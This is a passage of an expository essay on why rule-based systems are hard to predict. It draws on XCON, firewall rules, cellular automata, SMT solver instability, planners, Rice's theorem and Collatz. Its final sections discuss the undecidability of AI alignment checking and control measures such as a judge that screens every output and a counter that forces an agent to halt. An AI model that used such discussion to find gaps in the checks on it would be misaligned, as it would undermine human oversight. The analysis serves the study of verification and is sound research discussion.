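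DEC's remedy was to rewrite XCON in a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit". RIME required programmers to state the order of tasks and the role of each rule, which the old rules had often left to the engine's policy for choosing which rule to run next. Soloway and colleagues evaluated RIME's potential while the new version of XCON was still being built, so their evaluation can't establish how much the restructuring helped.

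In *Quality time*, Li (1991) went further than any of them and concluded that rule-based systems are unmaintainable, untestable and unreliable. XCON's record doesn't support that last claim. XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and was 95% to 98% accurate, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. DEC could therefore predict fairly well how often XCON would be right, but its engineers found the rules increasingly hard to change.

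### Errors in firewall rules

A firewall controls what traffic may enter or leave a network. A typical firewall checks its rules in order and applies the first one that matches. If rule 12 lets a partner company reach every server, a later rule that blocks outsiders from the payroll server has no effect on the partner. Someone who reads only the later rule will wrongly conclude that the partner can't reach the payroll server.

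*A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Avishai Wool, 2004) examined 37 rule sets from corporate firewalls for 12 kinds of error. Wool measured each rule set's complexity by adding the number of rules, named objects they refer to (such as groups of addresses), and pairs of network connections between which traffic could flow. More complex rule sets tended to have more errors. His larger follow-up, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), covered products from two manufacturers and found the same tendency.

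These studies count mistakes in use at real companies, which the laboratory experiments with laypeople could not do. They are less informative about how rules interact, because some of Wool's errors are visible in a single rule, such as one that admits every type of traffic from outside. A longer list gives its administrator more chances to write such a rule. The correlation probably reflects carelessness and poor visibility as well as interference between rules.

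### What modules can and cannot contain

Dividing a system into modules can limit which rules affect each other. If DEC had divided 6,200 rules into 62 modules of 100, with interactions only inside a module, the number of pairs to consider would have fallen from over 19 million to about 307,000. Wright and colleagues report that XCON's maintainers split its rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialize in part of the product range. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) considers grouping closely dependent rules in the system that helped plan the telescope's observations, so that somebody making a change would need to know less about the rest.

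Designers can also make the choice between rules explicit. Yen and colleagues built a system in which each operation has its own stated policy for choosing among the methods that apply. When displaying a car's status, for example, the system can select every applicable warning, so the driver sees both low tire pressure and low brake fluid. Yen and colleagues argued that explicit policies make rules more predictable than implicit ones, but they illustrated the benefits with a simple example, not a rule base the size of XCON.

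AT&T's configurator, PROSE, used a language that checks descriptions against each other. For example, two kinds of circuit pack share the seven slots on one type of shelf, so a rule limits the number of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. If an order breaks the limit, the system detects the contradiction. Wright and colleagues, who were judging their own product, said this checking made the knowledge easier to maintain and improved the output.

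Modules still have to exchange information, and the exchange can cause problems, as it did with the two booksellers' programs, which belonged to different companies and exchanged only prices. Dividing a system into modules reduces the number of places where interactions can occur, but somebody still has to work out what happens when the modules respond to each other.

A simple limit on prices can help even if nobody works out how the rules interact. Eisen noticed that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. If profnath's program had refused to go above $500, bordeebook's rule could never have set a price above about $635, regardless of the starting prices or the number of rounds. A manager could have known this without calculating the daily prices.

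### Predicting the coarse facts

The price ceiling suggests a more general reply to the doubts about interaction: coarse facts about a system may be predictable even when its details are not. Cellular automata are a good test of this because their rules are very simple. The kind that Stephen Wolfram studied most closely is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new color depends on its current color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, one for each pattern. There are therefore 2⁸, or 256, possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

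Rule 254 turns a cell black if it or either neighbor is black. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a row with 2n + 1 black cells after n steps, so anyone can predict the millionth row immediately. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. If a cell or its right neighbor is black, the cell takes the color opposite to its left neighbor's, and otherwise it copies its left neighbor. From one black cell, the middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no obvious pattern.

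Wolfram (1985) argued in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that many systems are computationally irreducible, which means that no one can predict their behavior with much less work than running them step by step. Reading the rules of such a system more carefully won't reveal a shortcut. Irreducibility is a conjecture for rule 30, and Wolfram offered a prize in 2019 for settling a version of it. The case for rule 110 is stronger because Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row.

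Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, asked whether such automata become easier to predict at a coarser scale. They grouped neighboring cells into blocks and gave each block a single color based on its contents. If a block contains N cells, one step of the coarse version stands for N steps of the original. The coarse version counts as correct only if it always gives the same result as running the original in full and then converting each block to its color.

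Rule 146 is an example readers can check by hand. It makes a cell black in three cases: when the cell and both neighbors are black, when only the left neighbor is black, and when only the right neighbor is black. From most starting rows it produces an irregular pattern. But three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells in the row before, because the neighborhoods of adjacent cells overlap and no other combination of the three cases fits together. For the same reason, the five must have come from seven, and the seven from nine.

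If we divide the row into blocks of three cells and look at it every third step, a block is solid black only if it and both its neighbors were solid black at the previous look. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, a much simpler automaton. New solid black blocks never appear, and an isolated run of 100 will be gone after 50 looks, or 150 steps. A person can know both facts in advance without being able to predict a given cell's color.

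Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, which include rule 30, and it was unclear whether larger blocks would have worked. The 240 include rule 110, which can carry out any computation, so an automaton whose details are irreducible can still be predictable in some useful respects.

A coarse version may leave out what someone wants to know. The blocks of rule 146 show when the last solid stretch will vanish, but almost nothing about the irregular pattern that remains. Israeli and Goldenfeld could accept whatever coarse description their search found, but a depot manager who has to know whether a lithium battery will ever go by air can't switch to an easier question.

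## Search over large spaces of possible inferences

The depot's first engine applied three rules to a parcel and stopped because no other rule qualified. Many symbolic systems never reach that point. A theorem prover, for example, tries to prove a given statement by deriving new statements from old ones, and it can often do this forever. It stops when it finds a proof or runs out of time. The rules determine what follows from the knowledge base, but the prover's output depends on which derivations it finds before it stops.

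Suppose an engine can take 10 inference steps at each point, and the proof it needs is 20 steps long. There are then 10²⁰ possible chains of that length. At a billion chains per second, trying them all would take 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years. Trying all 12-step chains would take less than 17 minutes. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only three steps further in the same time, because each extra step multiplies the number of chains by ten.

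This calculation overstates the work because many chains contain the same steps in a different order. Twenty steps that don't depend on each other can come in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, all with the same result. An engine can save a lot of time by discarding duplicates, but the number of distinct possibilities still tends to grow exponentially with the length of the proof. The engine therefore has to try some before others and may never get to the rest.

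### How a planner orders its search

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Suppose the depot uses one to get parcels to an island. The planner keeps a list of places a parcel could reach, which at first contains only the depot. It repeatedly takes a place off the list and adds every place that is one leg further on. It stops when it reaches the island or has taken 50 places off the list.

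The planner always picks the place with the lowest score, which estimates how many legs remain, and breaks ties alphabetically. A van can take a parcel from the depot to Harbor, where a ship leaves for the island, or to Airport 1. Airport 1 has a direct flight to the island and flights to 60 other airports, Airport 2 to Airport 61, none of which serves the island. The estimate is crude and gives Harbor and every airport a score of 1.

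On a normal day, the planner tries Airport 1 before Harbor and sends the parcel by air. If a storm cancels the direct flight, the planner adds the other 60 airports to its list. They all come before Harbor in the alphabet, so it reaches its search limit without checking Harbor. If an employee renamed the airports Terminal 1 to Terminal 61, Harbor would come first in the alphabet and the planner would try it first.

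| Names of the airports | Direct flight running | Direct flight canceled |
|---|---|---|
| Airport 1 to Airport 61 | van, then plane | no route found |
| Terminal 1 to Terminal 61 | van, then ship | van, then ship |

The planner's answer is different in both columns, although nobody has changed a route, a rule or the goal. "No route found" is also misleading, because the planner tried only 50 places on the map. Raising the limit to 100 would solve the problem here, but not if each of the 60 airports led to 60 more.

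Real provers also rely on scores, limits and tie-breaking. The prover Vampire puts statements it has derived but not yet used into two queues, one ordered by age and one by length. It draws from them in a set ratio, such as one old statement for every ten short ones. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the solvers it studied typically break ties by the order in which statements appear in the input. It compares this to the butterfly effect, because a small change in the input can send the search down a path that takes exponentially more or less time.

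### Verdicts that depend on names and order

The solvers in that study are SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which automatically check logical formulas about things like whole numbers and arrays. Engineers use them to prove that programs are correct. A verification tool translates the question of whether a program can violate its specification into a query for the solver. If the solver shows that no violation is possible, it has proved that the program meets its specification. It may instead find a violation, return "unknown" or run out of time.

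In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how often changes that don't affect a query's meaning still affect a solver's answer. They took 17,043 queries from six completed verification projects and altered each one by shuffling its statements, renaming its symbols or giving the solver a different random seed. They made 60 versions of each query by each method and gave the solver, Microsoft's Z3, a minute for each. Roughly, they classified a query as unstable if Z3 proved between 5% and 95% of its versions, or if the methods gave conflicting results.

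With the newest version of Z3, 2.6% of all queries were unstable, as were 5.0% of those in the worst project. Even a small share matters because a program counts as verified only if the solver proves all of its queries, so one unstable query can prevent verification. One project, a database program, had 155 unstable queries out of 5,325. Zhou and colleagues also tried longer time limits, up to two and a half minutes. In the two projects for which they plotted the effect, the share of unstable queries fluctuated at the shorter limits and then stayed about the same. They thought their figures probably understated the instability developers encounter, because developers usually fix the most unstable proofs before finishing a project.

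Failure in this study meant a timeout or an "unknown". The names and order therefore affected whether engineers got a proof, but they didn't turn a proved claim into a refuted one. A missing proof matters less to an engineer who waits for one before releasing a program than to a system that acts when no proof is found. If the depot sends a parcel by air unless its solver can prove the parcel hazardous, renaming a symbol could keep the solver from finding that proof, and the depot would then send a hazardous battery by air.

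Changes to the solver can have the same effect as changes to the query. Zhou and colleagues found 285 queries that were stable in one version of Z3 but unstable in another released about a year later. Developers had made 1,453 sets of changes to the code in between. Two of these sets, which added or deleted 31 lines in total, accounted for 192 of the 285 queries. Both altered the order in which Z3 arranges the parts of "or" statements. A programmer could read all 31 lines in a few minutes without knowing which proofs they would break.

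More recent measurements suggest that the problem gets worse as queries get harder. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran Z3 and another solver, cvc5, on 60,000 shuffled queries from two kinds of program analysis and a solver competition. For each query, they divided the standard deviation of the running times by the mean, so that slow queries wouldn't look unstable just because they were slow. Slower queries still varied more. The share of unstable queries was near zero in the easiest group but reached 29% for Z3 in a group chosen because at least one solver had timed out. Some queries took nearly sixteen minutes with their statements in the original order and almost no time with them in the best order.

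Adding a true but unnecessary statement can also make a solver fail. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024) attributed 78% of the instability in existing sets of verification queries to irrelevant context. In monotonic logic, every conclusion that followed before a statement was added still follows afterward, but the solver may no longer reach it in time. Someone who maintains a large monotonic knowledge base therefore can't assume that the system will still give its old answers after an addition.

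Vampire, which searches in a different way, is also sensitive to order. In one experiment, it attempted a standard library of problems with shuffled input, random tie-breaking and about 15 seconds per attempt. It solved 8,720 problems on every run and another 965 on only some runs. The total averaged 9,319 per run, with a standard deviation of about 12. From these figures, someone could predict the next run's total to within about 0.3%, but not whether Vampire would solve a particular one of the 965.

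### Running times with heavy tails

Even when a solver is certain to find an answer eventually, its running time may be unpredictable. Many puzzles and scheduling problems can be stated as satisfiability problems, in which a solver tries to assign true or false to each variable so that a whole formula is true. Carla Gomes and Bart Selman studied solvers that make some choices at random. They observed that running times on satisfiable formulas have a heavy-tailed distribution across different random seeds, as *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2024) recounts.

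In a heavy-tailed distribution, very long runs are rare but much more common than one would expect from the typical run. Suppose the share of runs that last longer than t seconds is 1/t, for any t above 1. Half the runs finish within two seconds, but one in twenty takes more than 20 seconds and one in a thousand more than 1,000. The theoretical average is infinite, so the measured average will not settle down as an engineer times more runs.

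A solver can take advantage of this pattern by stopping early and restarting with a new seed. If it restarts every two seconds in the example, each attempt has an even chance of success. After 20 seconds, one search in 1,024 will still be unfinished, compared with one in twenty without restarts.

Restarts can greatly reduce solving time. *Restart method and exponential acceleration of random 3-SAT instances resolutions* (2002) describes a solver that took about a day to solve random formulas with 500 variables. With restarts, the same solver on the same computer solved ones with 1,000 variables in 15 minutes.

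*Exponentially hard problems are sometimes polynomial*, from the same year, explains the gain mathematically. For formulas with N variables of the kind in that test, the work in a single complete run grows like 2^(0.035N). But with a probability of about 2^(−0.011N), a run makes no fatal early choice and finishes in time proportional to N. The solver can therefore expect to restart about 2^(0.011N) times, so its total work grows like N × 2^(0.011N). With 1,000 variables, ignoring constant factors, a single complete run takes about 34 billion steps, while the restart method takes about 2 million.

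Restarts don't always help. In the experiments in *Counting-Based Search* (2014), restarts made every search method worse on the Market Split Problem. Even where they work, they mainly improve predictions about many runs. An engineer can learn how often a solver will finish within a minute, but she can't tell in advance whether a particular run will.

### Attempts to make search more stable

Amrollahi and colleagues interviewed users of SMT solvers and ranked more than 100 issues by how often they came up. Instability ranked second, and many of these users said they would accept slower solvers if they were more stable.

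Amrollahi and colleagues tried to convert every query into a standard form before passing it to the solver. If two queries differ only in symbol names and statement order, a perfect method would turn them into the same text, and a deterministic solver would then treat them identically. They showed that perfect standardization is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem with no known efficient general method. Their approximate method sorts the statements by structure, renames the symbols and sorts again. On nearly 58,000 queries, it reduced the variation in running time in every category, though by very different amounts. In one category the measure of variation for cvc5 fell from 286 to 4, while in another the measure for Z3 fell only from 559 to 545.

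Putting queries in a standard form makes a solver more consistent, but it doesn't let anyone predict the answer, and the solver may even fail consistently. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, describe a query that the solver Z3 solved with every random seed they tried. When the verification tool standardized the query's names, Z3 failed with every seed.

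Cebeci and colleagues conjecture that most of the instability engineers experience comes from fixable engineering problems and not from the inherent difficulty of search. They investigated 11 unstable queries. Six failed because of bugs in Z3 and two because of unsuitable settings, while in the other three Z3 worked as designed but not as users expected. They illustrate the last group with a query that amounts to the following two statements:

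1. Parcel 0 is late or parcel 0 is lost.
2. No parcel is late and no parcel is lost.

These statements contradict each other, but Z3 has an instruction to apply statement 2 to a parcel only when a claim that the parcel is late becomes relevant to the search. If Z3 first guesses that parcel 0 is late, it applies statement 2 and finds the contradiction. It also does so if it first guesses that the parcel isn't lost, because statement 1 then requires the parcel to be late. But if Z3 guesses that the parcel is lost, or that it isn't late and must therefore be lost, statement 1 is already satisfied. Whether the parcel is late is then irrelevant to the search, so Z3 never applies statement 2 and returns "unknown". When Cebeci and colleagues modified Z3 to make these guesses at random, it found the contradiction half the time.

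These cases show that some instability has ordinary causes, but they are weak evidence about how much of it does. Cebeci and colleagues didn't choose the 11 queries systematically, and those from the Mariposa collection were among its simpler ones. The diagnosis was also laborious, taking several person-days per query after a few months of training.

A later fix gives the conjecture more support. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) examines the limit that stops a solver from applying general statements forever. Solvers assign a depth to each new expression and do not go beyond a maximum. In one example, the maximum depth is 3, f(0) is above 0 and f(3) is below 0. Rule A makes f(x + 1) greater than f(x) and adds 1 to the depth. Rule B, among other things, makes f(x + 2) greater than f(x), and it adds 3.

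If the solver uses rule A three times, it gets from f(0) to f(3) at depth 3, finds that f(3) must be above 0, and reports a contradiction. But if it uses rule B first, it reaches f(2) at depth 3 and records that depth. Rule A would then put f(3) at depth 4, so the solver doesn't apply it and answers "unknown". The procedure isn't confluent, because its answer depends on which rule it uses first.

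Cebeci and colleagues redefined an expression's depth as the depth of its shallowest derivation, regardless of which derivation the solver finds first. Their method, which is in Z3 from version 5.0, reduced switches between a proof and "unknown" by 94% on the unstable core of the Mariposa collection, but that core contains only 60 queries. The figure also excludes instability that shows up as timeouts, although timeouts fell slightly too. The paper is work in progress, and some of its proofs are only sketches.

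*Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues) diagnoses and repairs specific unstable proofs, and *Instability Track for SMT-COMP* (Shah, Zhou and colleagues) proposes scoring solvers on stability in the field's main competition. If all this work succeeds, renaming a symbol will rarely change a verdict, but an engineer with a new and difficult query will still usually have to run the solver to find out whether it can answer in time.

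### From unpredictable moves to predictable results

The searches discussed so far had results that were hard to predict, but people can sometimes predict a search's result confidently without being able to predict any of its steps. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov's essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, in The New York Review of Books, describes a machine that evaluated 200 million possible moves per second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Its makers couldn't have predicted its moves during a game, just as Samuel couldn't predict those of his checkers program.

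They still had good reason to expect strong play. Levy (1997) compared two decades of predictions about computer chess with extrapolations that don't require predicting individual moves. These extrapolations were based on the number of positions programs examined per second and on their yearly gains in strength.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses this kind of knowledge using the example of Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same next move for both. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he can still make a testable prediction, which is that the game will probably end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

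His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that the car will reach the airport, even without knowing where the trip starts. To predict this, he has to know that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it and knows the city.

Yudkowsky found it remarkable that someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps. A reader replied in the comments that all control systems work this way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C knows roughly how warm the room will be next week, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reply makes the phenomenon less mysterious but doesn't weaken the argument. In both cases, the prediction works because the system adjusts its actions to the circumstances and the person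 knows its goal.

The outcome of a search can sometimes be predicted from the system's goal and competence, and explicit rules help with part of this. A planner's goal is usually a short statement that anyone can read, and it may reveal more about where the system will end up than a thousand of its rules. Competence is harder to judge by reading. Engineers learned how often the theorem prover Vampire succeeds by running it many times, and the depot's planner looked competent until a storm canceled a flight.

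Someone who can predict an outcome may also know little about the side effects of reaching it. Yudkowsky can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing whether his friend will speed past a school on the way. This problem is easy to miss in chess because the rules limit what a player can do, and almost nothing matters except who wins. Under either set of airport names, a manager could correctly predict that the depot's planner would get a parcel to the island on a normal day. But the parcel would go by plane under one set and by ship under the other, which matters if it contains a lithium battery. Likewise, the owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have predicted record output without foreseeing his bankruptcy.

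A planner that searches further will reach its goal more often, but it will also find routes that its designers never considered, and some of these may have effects they would have ruled out. The depot can forbid the planner to return any route that puts a lithium battery on a plane. If the planner checks every route against that condition, the manager can rely on the condition being met without predicting the route, but she has to think of the condition first.

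## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it leaves open

Suppose the depot's manager requires that no lithium battery ever go by air. She wants a program that can read any rule base and correctly determine whether it always meets that condition. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that rules out such a program for any rule language above a certain expressive power. Faster computers and clearer rules wouldn't help. The theorem holds even if the checker has the full text of the rules and the engine, and no time limit.

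### The halting problem

Rice's theorem rests on the older result that the halting problem is undecidable. The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program eventually stops on that input or runs forever. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single procedure answers every one of them correctly in finite time. The proof for the halting problem goes back to a paper Turing published in 1936.

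Suppose somebody has a checker that takes the text of any program and always answers correctly whether it stops. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use a short program to show what goes wrong. A version of it, here named Contrary, has three lines:

1. Ask the checker whether Contrary stops.
2. If the answer is yes, run forever.
3. If the answer is no, stop.

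Contrary runs forever if the checker's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Either answer is wrong, so no such checker exists. Contrary can run the checker because the checker is a program that Contrary can include as a part. Contrary can also refer to itself, because programmers have a standard technique for writing programs that reproduce their own text.

### Rice's theorem and its proof

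A semantic property is a property of what a program computes, not of how its text is written. Two programs that halt on the same inputs and give the same answers either both have the property or both lack it. The property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one doesn't. Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can take the text of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether the program has the property.

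The proof shows that a checker for such a property would also solve the halting problem. It has two cases, depending on whether a program that runs forever on every input has the property.

Take a property that the silent program lacks, such as "assigns every parcel a route". Choose any program that has the property, for example one that sends everything by ship. Now suppose somebody wants to know whether a program P stops on an input w. She writes a new program that does the following with each parcel:

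1. Run P on w, ignoring the parcel for now.
2. Once P has stopped, send the parcel by ship.

If P stops on w, the new program assigns every parcel a route. If P runs forever, the new program never reaches its second line, so it behaves exactly like the silent program and lacks the property. By running a checker on the new program, we could therefore determine whether P stops on w. No procedure can do that for every P and w, so the checker can't exist.

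The manager's condition needs the other case. The silent program meets this condition, because a program that never answers never puts a battery on a plane. So the second line must come from a program that breaks the condition, such as one that sends everything by air. The new program then breaks the condition if P stops on w and meets it if P runs forever, so a checker for the condition would again solve the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives essentially this proof and handles the silent program by swapping roles in the same way.

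The checker can read both lines of the new program and every line of P, but it has no way to work out their consequences. The argument from readable rules depends on the unsupported assumption that a reader can work them out.

A person who checks rules by a fixed method is carrying out a procedure, so Rice's theorem applies to her as well as to a program. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can recognize mathematical truths that no machine can prove. Panigrahy and Sharan recount a central objection, which is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

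### A general computer made of if-then rules

These limits can apply even to systems of simple if-then rules. The following system has a left and a right bin of tokens and is always in one of three modes: counting, refilling or tripling. It starts in counting mode with some tokens in the left bin and none in the right.

1. If the mode is counting and the left bin has at least two tokens, remove two and put one in the right bin.
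2. If the mode is counting and the left bin is empty, switch to refilling.
3. If the mode is counting, the left bin has one token and the right bin is empty, stop.
4. If the mode is counting, the left bin has one token and the right bin is not empty, empty the left bin and switch to tripling.
5. If the mode is refilling and the right bin is not empty, move one token from right to left.
6. If the mode is refilling and the right bin is empty, switch to counting.
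7. If the mode is tripling and the right bin is not empty, remove one token from it and put six in the left bin.
8. If the mode is tripling and the right bin is empty, put four tokens in the left bin and switch to counting.

With three tokens on the left, rule 1 leaves one token in each bin, and rule 4 empties the left bin. Rule 7 then puts in six tokens and rule 8 adds four, for a total of ten. In general, the rules halve an even number, and triple an odd number and add one. This is the procedure from the earlier example, which Lothar Collatz devised in 1937. Only one rule qualifies at a time, so the engine's policy for choosing between rules makes no difference.

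Other rules for the same two bins can do much more. A system that can only add tokens, remove tokens and test whether a bin is empty is a two-counter machine. In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky showed that such machines can carry out any computation a computer can, provided that the bins have no size limit and the input is in a suitable code. They do this by storing several numbers in one bin. For example, 360 tokens can represent the numbers 3, 2 and 1, because 360 is 2³ × 3² × 5¹. To add one to the first number, the rules double the tokens, using the other bin as a workspace. To test whether the first number is zero, they check whether the number of tokens is odd. Three numbers stored this way are enough to represent a program's whole memory, although the computation will be extremely slow.

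Each instruction of a two-counter machine can be written as one or two rules as plain as the eight above. Suppose the depot's knowledge base contains a set of these token rules and the rule "if the token system has stopped and the parcel contains a lithium battery, then its route is air". To find out whether a lithium battery can ever go by air, the manager has to determine whether the token system stops, and no procedure can do that for every set of token rules.

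### Collatz and Conway

A reader may understand the Collatz rules perfectly and still learn little from them about how a sequence will behave. Starting from 26, the sequence reaches 1 in 10 steps and never rises above 40. From 28, it takes 18 steps and peaks at 52. But from 27, it takes 111 steps and peaks at 9,232. Anyone can work out these figures by following the rules, but nobody has proved that every starting number reaches 1.

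The Collatz conjecture was apparently still open in late 2026. In June, Exame's *O 'meme' matemático que já consumiu gerações de pesquisadores* (2026) described it as unsolved after almost nine decades. ProofAtlas, an online collection of computer-checked mathematics, listed the full conjecture as open at the end of October. A month later, *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) used it as an example of a problem that is easy to state and hard to prove.

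Mathematicians know more about how often numbers reach 1 than about whether they all do. According to Exame, Terence Tao published a proof in 2019 that a version of the conjecture holds for "almost all" numbers, which still allows exceptions. In a paper on ProofAtlas that is still under review, Lech Mazur claims that some fixed share of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. The number 27 is not one of them, because it takes more than the roughly 34 steps that this limit would allow.

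In 1972, John Conway studied a wider family of rules. Each set of rules divides the current number by a fixed number and uses the remainder to choose a formula. The formula multiplies the current number by a fraction and may add a constant. In the Collatz rules, the divisor is 2. Conway proved that no procedure can determine, for every such set and every starting number, whether the sequence reaches 1. He proved this by encoding arbitrary programs as rules of this kind, much as Minsky encoded them as tokens.

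Conway's theorem applies to an infinite class of questions, and the Collatz conjecture is a single question, so the theorem doesn't show that the conjecture is unprovable. Any single yes-or-no question is decidable in the technical sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. Nobody has proved which answer is right for the conjecture, but somebody may.

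The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim related to the distribution of prime numbers, is a recent example. A programmer can write a program that searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one, but until recently nobody knew whether such a program would ever stop. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI model, and two independent groups confirmed the proof. If the proof is correct, people now know that the program will run forever, even though no general method solves the halting problem.

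### What a checker can still do

Rice's theorem is about methods that must work for every program, which people often overlook. In the forum thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, someone argued that an agent with another agent's source code couldn't reliably determine how the other makes decisions. A reply pointed out that the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about specific programs. A program that consists only of "return 0" obviously stops. Another commenter mentioned programming languages whose type checkers accept only programs that halt. Someone else objected that the original argument implies that nobody can show any property of any program.

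Rice's theorem also does not cover properties of a program's text. A procedure can always determine whether a rule base has more than 500 rules or contains the word "rail". Some of these properties guarantee something about behavior. If the clerk's text search finds no rule that assigns a route by rail, the system will never assign one. The search is sound but not complete, because it does not approve a rule base whose only rail rule has conditions that can never all hold. The check for loops in database rules that Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein proposed is also sound but not complete.

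Allowing the checker to answer "don't know" changes the halting proof. Suppose a checker always answers and never makes a false claim, and suppose Contrary runs forever if the checker certifies that it stops, and stops otherwise. The checker can't certify that Contrary stops without making a false claim, so Contrary stops. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that anyone who trusts the checker can prove this in a few lines, but the checker can never certify it. A programmer could add Contrary to a list of approved programs, but that would create a new checker, which couldn't certify a new version of Contrary written for it. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for checkers that give calibrated probabilities. Neither result shows how often a checker will have to answer "don't know" on the programs that engineers write.

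In practice, a bug in a proof checker's code can make it accept a false statement. In July 2026, the formal verification expert Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean, a program for checking proofs, had accepted. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reports that the disproof named no number that fails to reach 1. Kumar then found that the same method could make Lean accept a statement that is false by definition. Lean's core was missing a check, and its developers fixed the bug three days after he published the disproof.

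For the manager's condition, a simple search also works in one direction. If the depot's rules can send a battery by air, a program that tries every possible parcel, running each one a little longer in turn, will eventually find a case. If they can't, the program may search forever. The search can therefore always expose unsafe rules, but the manager has no method that can always show that safe rules are safe.

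A checker can also determine whether a program stops within a million steps on a given input by running it for up to a million steps. Rice's theorem doesn't apply here, because two programs can compute the same answers at different speeds. The manager could make the engine stop after a million steps and pass the parcel to a clerk. She would then know that no parcel will stay in the engine forever, but not how many will go to the clerk.

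Rice's theorem applies to both neural networks and symbolic systems if they can run arbitrary programs, whether or not their parts are readable. A network that passes fixed-size inputs through a fixed number of layers can't run arbitrary programs, and the same is true of a rule base with those limits. Such networks can still be very hard to check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that every known general method takes impractically long on the hardest large cases. It also cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that checking alignment over all inputs is undecidable for networks whose design lets them run any program.

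### Systems built to halt

Researchers disagree about what these theorems imply for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose building systems from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned, so that alignment is a property of the design.

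Melo and colleagues explain the idea in more detail in an earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They assume there is a judge, a program that looks at an input and the AI's output and either approves or rejects the output. A system is aligned if the judge would approve its output for every input. One way to guarantee this is to run the judge on each output before releasing it, and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one it approves. The depot's planner would work like this if it checked every route for batteries on planes. Nobody has to understand how the AI chose its output, but the judge has to capture what people want, which Melo and colleagues consider the main difficulty. The substitutions may also make the system less accurate.

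The AI also has to halt, because the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. A language model running as an agent in a loop may never stop, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces it to halt after a fixed number of steps. They claim that once a system is certain to halt, its alignment and other properties become decidable.

That claim needs a further assumption. Consider a depot program that numbers its parcels and does the following with parcel number t:

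1. Run program P on input w for t steps.
2. If P has stopped by then, send the parcel by air.
3. Otherwise, send the parcel by ship.

Every parcel gets a route after a limited number of steps. But the program will send some parcel by air only if P stops on w, so no procedure can check this property for all programs of this form, even though they all always halt. Melo and colleagues' claim does hold for one of their own examples, a neural network whose input has a fixed length of L bits, because a checker can try all 2^L inputs. At 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ inputs, and Melo and colleagues describe this approach as decidable but intractable.

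### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite, halting systems doesn't provide the guarantee people need. He relies on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of things together with facts about how they are related, such as a list of airports and the flights between them. A sentence of first-order logic can describe every member of the collection or some member, as in "every airport has a flight to some other airport". Trakhtenbrot proved that if the sentences can use at least one relation between pairs of things, no procedure can determine for every sentence whether it is true in all finite structures, or even list all the sentences that are.

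The proof again uses the halting problem. One can write out a finished run of a program P as a finite table with a row for each step. A sentence of first-order logic can say that the top row shows P's starting state, each later row follows from the one above it by P's instructions, and some row shows P stopping. A finite table that fits this description exists only if P stops, so the negation of the sentence is true in all finite structures only if P runs forever. Anyone can check a single table, but there is no limit to how large the tables can be.

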